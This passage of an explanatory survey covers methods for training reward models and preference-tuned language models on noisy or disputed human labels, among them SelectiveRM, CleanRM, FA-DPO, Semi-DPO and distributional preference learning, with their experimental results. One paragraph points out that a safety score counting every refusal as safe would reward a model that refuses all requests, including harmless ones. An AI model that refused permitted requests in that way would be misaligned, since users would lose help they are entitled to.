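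[(1 − ν) × loss of "good" − μ × loss of "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν)

and the loss for "bad" has μ and ν exchanged and the two losses swapped. If both rates equal ε, this is the robust DPO correction. If they are the true rates for each answer, Pan and colleagues show that the corrected loss again equals the clean loss on average.

The difficulty is in finding the rates. If 70 per cent of the marks on a pair favour A, the flip rate could be 30 or 70 per cent, as in the earlier example. Other rates are also possible if people disagree about which answer is better:

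| People who prefer A | Flip rate | Marks for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 70% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 0% | 70% | 70% |

More marks would only measure the 70 per cent more precisely. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable because different values of it predict exactly the same data.

If all pairs have the same flip rate, we can estimate it from a few clear cases. Suppose one answer gives the sum of 2 and 2 as 4, the other gives 5, and 20 per cent of the marks favour the second. Everyone prefers the first answer, so the flip rate must be 20 per cent for this pair and every other. If the rate depends on the pair, we can't use the sum to infer the flip rate for two long essays. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) makes the general point that a learner has to estimate a few constants for class-dependent errors, but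 whole functions of the input for example-dependent errors.

Methods for example-dependent errors therefore add assumptions. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar examples have similar error rates, because people tend to mislabel similar images in the same way. A method can then pool the marks on similar pairs, but pooling alone does not rule out any of the table's four rows. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each example's recorded label with those of its two nearest neighbours. If all three examples have the same correct label, their recorded labels work like three annotators' labels for one example. For preferences, this assumption fails when a single digit separates a correct answer from a wrong one.

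*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions, such as an upper limit on the error rate, and proposes using how inputs are distributed within each class. This helps little with preference pairs, because they do not cluster the way photographs of one person do.

### SelectiveRM

Pan and colleagues' first method, SelectiveRM, which they presented at ICML in 2026, avoids estimating error rates for individual examples. It leaves out labels that fit badly with the model's predictions for similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, and repeats these steps during training:

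1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. The method computes a cost for matching each recorded label with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the loss of the label under that prediction.
3. It finds the cheapest matching, but leaves a set share of the records unmatched.
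4. It trains the reward model on the matched records.

A correct label on a hard example can survive this selection. Suppose that an answer has the correct label "good" but the model gives it only a 20 per cent probability of being good, for a loss of 1.61. If a similar answer at a distance of 0.3 has a prediction of 80 per cent, the method can match the label with that prediction instead. The distance plus the loss is then only 0.3 + 0.22 = 0.52.

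Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate determines the share of records to leave out, so the ambiguity of high losses affects this share too. In the experiments, accuracy was highest when the share left out matched the true error rate.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets. HelpSteer has human ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has ratings by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful an answer is. They turned the ratings into two classes, high and low, and treated these labels as correct. They then flipped 20 per cent of the training labels in each direction and tested the reward models on unflipped labels.

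The accuracy measure is R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the average for every answer scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On HelpSteer, ordinary training reached 0.087, Co-teaching 0.119, the best competing method 0.275 and SelectiveRM 0.308. SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

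Leaving records out mattered slightly more than comparing texts. On HelpSteer, a version that left records out but ignored the distance between texts reached 0.279, while one that used the distance but had to match every record reached 0.259.

Class imbalance lowers HelpSteer's scores, a problem that would not arise with preference pairs. The published errors imply that the smaller of its two classes has about a tenth of the test labels. If the training data is similar, about 100 of 1,000 labels belong to the smaller class. Flipping 20 per cent of all labels leaves 80 of those correct and wrongly adds 180 from the larger class, so more than two thirds of the records labelled as the smaller class are wrong. With preference pairs, randomly swapping the order of the two answers makes the classes equally common, so 20 per cent of the records in each would be wrong.

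### CleanRM

CleanRM, from October 2026, does estimate error rates for each answer. It gets the missing information from a small set of labels known to be correct, which a developer could collect by asking experts or several annotators. Training has two stages:

1. A small network reads each answer and predicts its two error rates, μ and ν. The method uses them to convert each recorded label into an estimate of the correct one. It adjusts the network until the answers and their converted labels resemble the answers and labels in the clean set, again using optimal transport.
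2. A reward model trains on the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using the predicted rates.

With 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the conversion is

(recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose that μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1. A recorded 1 then becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.17. These values are right on average, though each looks odd on its own. A good answer gets a 1 in 70 per cent of cases and a 0 in 30 per cent, so its average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. For a bad answer, the average is 0.

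Pan and colleagues prove that the predicted rates approach the true ones under certain conditions. One is that the clean set contains both good and bad answers close to every noisy example. This condition is hard to meet with a small set, especially for unusual prompts.

The experiments used the same three datasets, with 5 per cent of the training data as the clean set, which is fewer than 2,000 labels for HelpSteer. To make the flips depend on the answer, Pan and colleagues trained a separate model on the correct labels and used its predicted probabilities to set the flip rate for each answer. The table shows R² on clean test labels. TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, was the strongest competing method overall.

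| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| CleanRM with one global error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |

On HelpSteer, a model trained on low-loss examples, the approach Co-teaching uses, did only as well as guessing the average. Using a single error rate instead of individual ones removed almost half of CleanRM's gain over ordinary training on HelpSteer, 60 per cent on UltraFeedback and about three quarters on PKU-SafeRLHF. But the rate of label flips in this test varied between answers by design, so a single rate was bound to fit badly. The result shows how much such variation can matter, but not how much real error rates vary.

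SelectiveRM came within 0.06 of CleanRM on every dataset without using any clean labels. CleanRM also had a higher average absolute error on HelpSteer than a method called NDX (0.163 compared with 0.076). But CleanRM needed few clean labels. On UltraFeedback, its R² stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the clean set and a flip rate of 20 per cent.

### Safety scores after training

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train language models with 20 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, then judged the trained models' answers to three sets of prompts designed to get around safety training. The table gives the percentage of answers judged safe.

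| Language model | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary training | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SelectiveRM | 72.7 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Ordinary training | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | SelectiveRM | 64.8 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | CleanRM | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

CleanRM raised the scores by 11 to 23 points. SelectiveRM raised them by 6 to 15 points here but by only 1 to 5 in its own paper, which used older language models, a different judge and a different set of flips. The size of the benefit evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

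The score also counts every refusal as safe, so a model that refused all requests would get 100 per cent. The tests did not measure whether the trained models still answered harmless questions.

In both studies, the experimenters flipped labels themselves, so the results do not show whether either method finds mistakes that people made. The labels are two-class ratings of single answers, and Pan and colleagues leave extending CleanRM to comparisons for future work. Each answer has a correct label only because the studies treat the original rating as correct, even where the rater made a mistake or another careful rater could reasonably have disagreed.

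### FA-DPO and errors in pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each preference pair. Their method, FA-DPO, needs no clean labels. It predicts the flip probability ε from six numbers, namely the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their DPO scores. Its loss is

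−log[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability for the recorded preference. Training alternates between the language model and the formula for ε, after a warm-up period.

For a given ε, this loss produces the same push as RE-PO with a reliability of 1 − ε, except that the reliability belongs to the pair rather than the annotator. At ε = 0.1 and a score gap of −3, for example, the push is again 0.26. If the predicted flip probability ε is above one half, the push changes direction. At ε = 0.8 and a gap of zero, it is −0.30, so the model learns to prefer the rejected answer.

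Xu and colleagues tested this with flips that depend on the pair. They used a formula to calculate each pair's flip probability from features of the same kind, then flipped every pair with a probability above 80 per cent. They adjusted the formula so that the desired share of pairs was flipped. The table shows the percentage of clean UltraFeedback test pairs that the small language model Pythia-1B ordered correctly.

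| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 70.8 |

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, Robust DPO did worse than random guessing, although the same rate had not hurt it in the film-review experiment. The flips in that experiment were spread evenly, while here they covered almost every pair of a certain kind. FA-DPO's accuracy barely changed. With larger models and the same flip rate, FA-DPO reached 79 per cent accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65 for DPO, and 78 per cent with Mistral-7B, compared with 62 for DPO.

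The improvement in the answers was less consistent. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, FA-DPO raised Pythia-1B's win rate against the model before preference training from 64 to 70 per cent on UltraFeedback. On HH Golden, a dataset with larger differences between the preferred and rejected answers, it raised the win rate from 27 to 79 per cent. On UltraFeedback without added flips, DPO and FA-DPO both had win rates of about 67 per cent.

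The test made the flips unusually easy to predict. FA-DPO's estimated flip probabilities had correlations of 0.94 with the true ones and 0.95 with the average length of the two answers. The flipped pairs were therefore mostly the long ones, and length was one of the features FA-DPO used. Real mistakes may depend on things harder to measure, such as whether an annotator knew the subject.

FA-DPO avoids the identification problem by assuming that the same scoring rule applies to all pairs. If the marks on short pairs favour accurate answers and the marks on long pairs favour inaccurate ones, it can identify the marks on the long pairs as flipped. But if people really want something different from long answers, it would treat their preferences as mistakes.

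### Nine annotators with the same bias

None of FA-DPO's features depends on which answer the annotator marked. The method can learn that labels are flipped more often when the two answers differ greatly in length, but it assigns the same flip probability whether the annotator marked the longer answer or the shorter one. It therefore cannot represent the simplest shared bias, a preference for long answers.

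*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this bias among the common errors in preference data, along with a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. Annotators may also favour answers that flatter them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors caused by changes in an annotator's state during the work. A tired annotator might judge a series of pairs by answer length, so the errors in that series would have a common cause.

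Agreement between annotators can show how reliable they are, but only if their mistakes are independent. Two annotators who agree on 82 per cent of pairs could both be 90 per cent reliable, or one could be perfect and the other 82 per cent reliable. A third annotator can distinguish these cases. If all three are 90 per cent reliable, any two of them agree 82 per cent of the time. If one is perfect and the others are 82 per cent reliable, those two agree only 70 per cent of the time. *InstanT* (2023) generalises this result by showing that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an example's error rates. The theorem applies when the probabilities of all combinations of three labels are known, and a single set of three labels does not provide them.

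Now suppose that ten annotators mark the same 1,000 pairs. The longer answer is better in 700 of them and the shorter one in 300. Nine annotators always mark the longer answer, and the tenth always marks the better one. A method that estimates reliability from agreement gets the following result:

| | True reliability | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine biased annotators | 70% | 100% |
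| The careful annotator | 100% | 70% |

The nine biased annotators form the majority, so they always agree with it. The careful annotator disagrees with them on 300 pairs, and the method counts all 300 as that annotator's mistakes. Two biased annotators and one careful one would produce the same estimates.

Adding biased annotators makes the method more certain that the longer answer is better. If the longer answer is always better, only the careful annotator made mistakes, and that pattern of 300 mistakes has some probability P. If the careful annotator is right, nine people made mistakes on the same 300 pairs. The method treats their mistakes as independent, so it assigns this a probability of P⁹, which is vastly smaller than P.

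The estimates then affect every pair that these annotators mark. When a method combines votes by multiplying odds, a careful annotator whose reliability is estimated at 70 per cent contributes odds of 2.3 to 1. Each biased annotator contributes odds of 99 to 1, even if the method caps their estimated reliability at 99 per cent, so a single one can overrule the careful annotator. The careful annotator also loses influence under RE-PO once RE-PO's model has learned the bias.

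Partial-label learning has the same problem at an ambiguity degree of 1, when a wrong label such as Boris accompanies Anna in every caption and the two labels tie. Shared bias is worse, because nine of the ten marks omit the correct answer on the 300 pairs where the shorter answer is better. This is more like a set of captions that name Boris under every photograph of Anna and usually omit Anna.

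Additional captions can help if some of them name Anna without Boris. Evidence from outside the biased group can do the same for preferences. If an expert without the bias checks 20 of the 1,000 pairs, chosen at random, the probability that none of them has a better short answer is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1 per cent, so the check is almost certain to expose the nine. Pairs of equally long answers are also useful because length cannot influence those marks. If a model's developer knows that length has no value in itself, the model could learn what makes answers good from those pairs alone.

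CleanRM can use such checks, since its error rates depend on an answer's content and could rise with the answer's length, but the people who write the clean labels must not share the bias. SelectiveRM is more vulnerable to a shared bias. When the biased annotators label similar answers consistently, the careful annotator's labels fit badly, so the method leaves them out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors resemble the systematic patterns of correct data.

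### Strong models with weak supervisors

A model can sometimes do better than the people or models that labelled its data, even when their mistakes are systematic. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4, the student, on labels from a much weaker supervisor, a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much the student closed the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the model trained on correct labels scores 90, a student that scores 75 has closed half the gap.

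On language classification tasks, the students clearly outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap with an additional loss term that encouraged it to keep its own confident predictions when the label differed. The results were much weaker for reward models, the case closest to preference data, where ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

The 2025 experiments on Iterative Label Refinement also had mixed results. The large models outperformed their weak supervisors but could not improve further by training on their own answers without the supervisors' comparisons.

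The CleanRM experiments also suggest that correcting labels helps more than using a larger model. On PKU-SafeRLHF with flipped labels, moving from LLaMA3.1-8B to the 70B version raised the R² of ordinary training from 0.635 to 0.673, while correcting the labels with CleanRM raised the 8B model's R² to 0.776. The flips in this test followed another model's predictions, so a capable model could learn the pattern of errors along with the correct labels.

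When a student outperforms its supervisor, the information missing from the labels comes from pretraining. Suppose that annotators mark 600 clear pairs correctly and choose the longer answer in 400 close ones, where it is better half the time. They are right on 800 of the 1,000 pairs. A model that learned to judge quality well in pretraining could learn "choose the better answer", treat the 200 wrong marks as noise, and outperform the annotators. It could also learn "choose the better answer, or the longer one if they are close", which fits all 1,000 marks. Because the second rule fits the marks better, the model learns the first only if quality is much easier for it to represent than the annotators' habit, or if training stops before it picks up the habit.

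The additional loss term of Burns and colleagues also assumes that the student is more likely to be right than the label when the two confidently disagree. This is reasonable when a strong model has a weak supervisor and pretraining has covered the task well. It is less safe when the annotators have a bias that is also common in human writing. A model that has learned from such text to associate length or confidence with quality may already share that bias, in which case trusting its predictions would reinforce the annotators' mistakes.

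## Disagreement without a single correct answer

The methods described so far treat a label that disagrees with the majority, or with the model, as a possible mistake. This makes sense when annotators identify the person in a photograph, because only one identification is correct. When people choose the better of two answers to a prompt, they can disagree without anyone being wrong.

### Four reasons for a split vote

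| Source | Example | What there is to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One answer names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney. An annotator clicks on Sydney by accident. | The mark that the annotator meant to give |
| Close call | Two summaries differ by a few words, and an annotator might choose either on another day. | A small score gap, but no clear winner |
| Different criteria | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer takes 356 words and the other 53. One annotator wants detail and another wants brevity. | Each annotator's criterion, if the data records who made each mark |
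| Different values | Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejects the idea and the other lists some. | What each group prefers, but no label that is correct for everyone |

The necklace and pet examples come from MultiPref, one of two datasets that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for disagreements. A clearer instruction, such as "prefer the shorter answer if both are accurate", would settle the necklace dispute. A developer could impose a rule for the pet question, but the annotators would still disagree about whether it was right.

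Im and Li analyse mislabelling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* These roughly match accidental errors and comparisons where the better answer is hard to pick. Neither kind covers disagreement between two groups that are each certain of opposite answers.

### What an 80–20 split can mean

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model can use disagreement to learn how far apart two answers' scores are. If 55 per cent of people prefer A, the gap is 0.2, and if 95 per cent do, it is 2.9. If everyone always chose the higher-scoring answer, the labels would be unanimous in both cases, and a reward model could learn which answer scores higher but not by how much. Replacing a split vote with the majority's choice therefore discards the strength of the preference, as the hinge loss does.

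As with the earlier 70–30 split, slips make the marks harder to interpret. If a share t of people prefer A and annotators have reliability r, A's share of the marks is

t × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r)

Several combinations give A exactly 80 per cent. The last column shows the factor by which the best policy would multiply the odds of A against B when the penalty β is 0.5.

| Reliability | People who prefer A | Score gap | Change in odds |
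|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 1.39 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 1.95 | 49 times |
| 0.8 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Asking the same people again might show which row is right. If their preferences are stable and their slips are independent, they give the same mark twice with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 100 per cent in the first row, 82 in the second and 68 in the third. If each judgment is instead a fresh random draw, their two marks match 68 per cent of the time in every row. However, someone who misreads an answer the same way both times will also appear to have a stable preference.

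Other pairs can help too. Suppose that A beats B with 80 per cent of the marks, and B beats C with 80 per cent. Bradley-Terry gaps add up, so each row predicts a different result for A against C:

- With a reliability of 1.0, the gap is 2.77 and A gets 94 per cent of the marks.
- With a reliability of 0.9, the gap is 3.89 and A gets 88 per cent.
- With a reliability of 0.8, everyone prefers A and slips leave it with 80 per cent.

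Distinguishing 94 per cent from 88 per cent takes a few hundred marks. The argument holds only if the Bradley-Terry model is right and slips are equally common on all three pairs.

Pairs with known answers, such as the simple sum discussed earlier, also show how reliable annotators are, but only on pairs of similar difficulty.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) obtained each annotator's labels for two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's ratings of two answers counts as a preference.

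| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which annotators preferred different answers | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs on which each answer had an annotator who significantly preferred it | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The first row excludes pairs on which every preference was slight or a tie, so it leaves out many close calls. The original public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so its annotators appeared to agree more than they did.

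Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
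| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the text of the answers can't show whether an annotator made a slip. If someone clicks the wrong button when comparing a long answer with a short one, the result looks like a disagreement about length. The errors in the last row are mistakes in the answers, which annotators may miss or consider unimportant.

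The overall rate of disagreement also does not show whether annotators made errors or had different preferences. If every pair had one correct answer and each of four annotators independently erred 12 per cent of the time, they would disagree on 40 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties, which is almost the same share as in MultiPref. But the study does show that annotators could reasonably disagree on many of the disputed pairs, so a method that treats every minority label as a flipped label is likely to remove some sincere preferences.

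### What published noise rates count

Pan and colleagues used estimated noise rates to argue that reward models need protection from wrong labels. Each estimate is the share of labels that Cleanlab flagged.

| Dataset | Type of label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings of harm | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Human ratings | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI ratings | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons | Human comparisons | 38.97% |
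| SHP | Human comparisons | 47.77% |

A flagged label may be a slip, a close call, a minority view or a mistake by the classifier. The counts don't separate these cases, so they are not flip rates.

The type of label also seems to matter more than who provided it. All three datasets with low rates contain ratings of single answers, and both datasets with high rates contain comparisons. The models Pan and colleagues used score one answer at a time. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 records in HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they probably treated each answer as a separate record. A good answer that lost to a better one would then be labelled "rejected", and a classifier that isn't given the better answer may well flag that label.

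This effect alone can be large. Suppose that a perfect judge of quality sees single answers from randomly matched pairs. An answer better than 80 per cent of the others wins 80 per cent of its comparisons, so the judge's best guess for it is "preferred", which is wrong a fifth of the time. Averaged over all answers, the judge's best guesses contradict 25 per cent of the labels even though every label is correct. (Cleanlab's rule for flagging labels is more complicated than this.)

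HH-RLHF also combines data collected under two sets of instructions. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can therefore win in one part and lose in the other without either label being wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for missing information such as which instruction an annotator followed. They estimated that the text itself explains 89 per cent of the variation in people's scores for answers in the helpfulness data, 77 per cent in the harmlessness data and only 53 per cent in the two combined. Some of the 39 per cent flagged in HH-RLHF may therefore reflect the developer's instructions.

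### One label for two groups

Suppose that 60 per cent of users always prefer a short answer and 40 per cent always prefer a long one. The annotators split the same way and make no mistakes. The table shows what a policy with β at 0.5 would do if it started out equally likely to give either answer.

| Training data | Short answers given | Satisfied users, first group | Satisfied users, second group | Satisfied users, overall |
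|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 69% | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| Majority's choice only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Separate scores for each group, with the user's group known | Depends on the user | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reducing the split to a single label satisfies slightly more users overall, but no one in the second group. The same people are left unsatisfied on every prompt where the groups differ in this way.

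Estimating each annotator's reliability can make things worse for the minority. Suppose every pair has a short and a long answer, the majority prefers the short one, and the minority prefers the long one. RE-PO starts with a reliability of 0.9 for everyone. If it trains for long enough, the majority's estimated reliability rises towards 1 and the minority's falls towards 0. Once the minority's estimate drops below 0.5, each of their votes for a long answer counts as evidence for the short one. The annotators with low estimated reliability on MultiPref may have been careless, or they may have had unusual tastes.

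With more than two answers, the result can even go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. The proof assumes that all pairs are compared equally often and that training includes a penalty on large scores. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

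| Answer | Share won against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators think A is best. Without C in the data, A would have won. The first group could also make A win by dishonestly marking C above B, which would reduce B's count to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

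Comparisons also don't show how much each group gains or loses. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that seeing this information loses them 1 point of benefit each, and that they make up 80 per cent of users. The other 20 per cent, the low-income students, gain 10 points each. Including the information gives an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of the marks are against it. If the low-income students gained only 1 point each, the marks would be the same but the average would be −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, however much data it has.

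### Giving each answer a range of scores

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, an answer's score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Disagreement about an answer then shows up as a large σ.

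Graded marks can distinguish a close call from a divided population, which simple marks on one pair can't do because both cases can produce a 50–50 split. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, a score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. If the difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3, 90 per cent of marks are ties and almost none are significant. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20 per cent are ties, and 45 per cent are significant preferences for one answer or the other.

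Standard reward models did not distinguish pairs where annotators agreed from pairs where they were divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. It predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they were strongly divided and 0.86 for ties.

They then tested how well different models identify pairs that divided annotators, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's mark. The bell-curve model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the best Bradley-Terry model. A model that predicted the full range of ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are modest, and they required training data with several annotators per pair.

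Siththaranjan and colleagues used a distributional model to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They compared reward models on pairs with one safe and one harmful answer:

| Reward model, trained on all of HH-RLHF | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
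| Distributional, using the lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when each answer was judged by the low end of its range. A low score under the harmlessness instructions was then effectively enough to reject an answer that was helpful but dangerous. A developer has to decide whether this is a good way to aggregate preferences. It suits dangerous requests better than disputes about length, where it would favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

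A single policy has to aggregate preferences in some way, because each user gets one answer. In the example with two groups, a policy that copied the split by giving the short answer 60 per cent of the time would satisfy only 52 per cent of users, while one that always gave it would satisfy 60 per cent. Modelling the groups helps most when the policy has information about who is asking or can get it. Otherwise, the developer can use the model of the groups to find prompts that need a deliberate decision.

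Pluralistic alignment is the idea that AI systems should serve people with different preferences. On an ambiguous prompt, a model could ask the user what they want or cover several interpretations in one answer. The usual automatic tests may penalise both approaches. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge chose a winner on 74 per cent of MultiPref pairs where people disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed. In a small sample of ambiguous prompts from WildBench, a benchmark with a similar judge, an answer that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

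### Semi-DPO

One annotator can also have conflicting criteria. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in text-to-image models. Given a prompt about a cow and her calf in a meadow, one image may match the prompt but look flat, while the other has fine textures but doesn't match. The annotator has to choose one, and DPO then trains the model towards everything about that image, including its flaws.

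They argue that this produces conflicting gradients, the directions in which training changes the model. For a quality such as texture, let a be the share of pairs in which the chosen image is better on that quality, and c the share in which it is worse. If the average sizes of the updates in the two groups are m_a and m_c, the variance of the progress on texture is at least

a × c × (m_a + m_c)²

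If all updates have size 1 and 30 per cent of them make the texture worse, the average progress is 0.4 per update, with a standard deviation of 0.92. After 100 independent updates, the total is about 40, with a standard deviation of about 9. The conflict slows training, but this calculation does not show that the model ends up in the wrong place.

The formula also does not distinguish errors from trade-offs. An annotator who chooses the flat image because it fits the prompt has not made a mistake. If most people choose this way, fitting the prompt matters more to them than texture, and a model should learn this preference.

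Their method, Semi-DPO, treats such pairs as unlabelled:

1. Five existing scoring models compare the images in each pair. A pair counts as clean only if all five agree with the annotator.
2. The image model trains on the clean pairs with DPO.
3. The trained model chooses a winner for each remaining pair, and the method keeps only its most confident choices.
4. The model trains again on the clean pairs and these new labels, and the last two steps repeat.

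In partial-label learning terms, this widens the candidate set of each doubtful pair to {A, B}. With only two labels, that is the same as removing the mark. This happens to 79 per cent of the data, since only 176,999 of 851,293 pairs are clean. The discarded marks include those that could show how people weigh one quality against another.

The third step can pick more than one winner per pair. Image models of this kind start from random noise and remove it in many steps, setting the composition early and the details later. Semi-DPO labels each denoising step separately, so one image can win on composition and the other on texture. Language models write their answers word by word and don't separate overall structure from details in this way, so this part of the method doesn't transfer directly.

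The model's labels were only fairly accurate, matching the annotators' on 59 per cent of held-out clean pairs early in image generation and on up to 73 per cent later. Semi-DPO therefore requires more confidence for labels in the early steps. The conflicting pairs had no correct labels to check against.

The table shows how often Semi-DPO's images beat those of ordinary DPO on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, according to six scoring models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the older and smaller of the two image models.

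| Judge | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| HPS v2 | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| PickScore | 76.3% | 42.9% |
| Aesthetic score | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| CLIP score | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| MPS | 69.0% | 60.5% |

The first five judges also selected the clean pairs, so the training data partly reflects their judgments. The last row, for MPS, is the best evidence here because MPS did not help select the pairs. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects, colours and positions, Semi-DPO raised the score from 43.0 to 47.3 with the older model but only from 58.0 to 58.4 with SDXL.

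Filtering and relabelling contributed similar amounts to the gain over ordinary DPO: filtering added 0.41 points to the average MPS score, and relabelling added a further 0.48. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports that, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average was 9.64 before preference training, 10.14 after ordinary DPO, 10.55 after training on the clean pairs alone, and 11.03 after two rounds of relabelling. The scoring models had learned from other data about images, so Semi-DPO also uses information that the noisy marks do not contain.

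### Changing the question instead of the algorithm

When annotators use different criteria, a developer can also try to get them to use the same ones. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a vehicle moves across a grid. The player loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants all learned these scoring rules before comparing pairs of short paths, so differences in their answers had to come from mistakes or from how they applied the rules.

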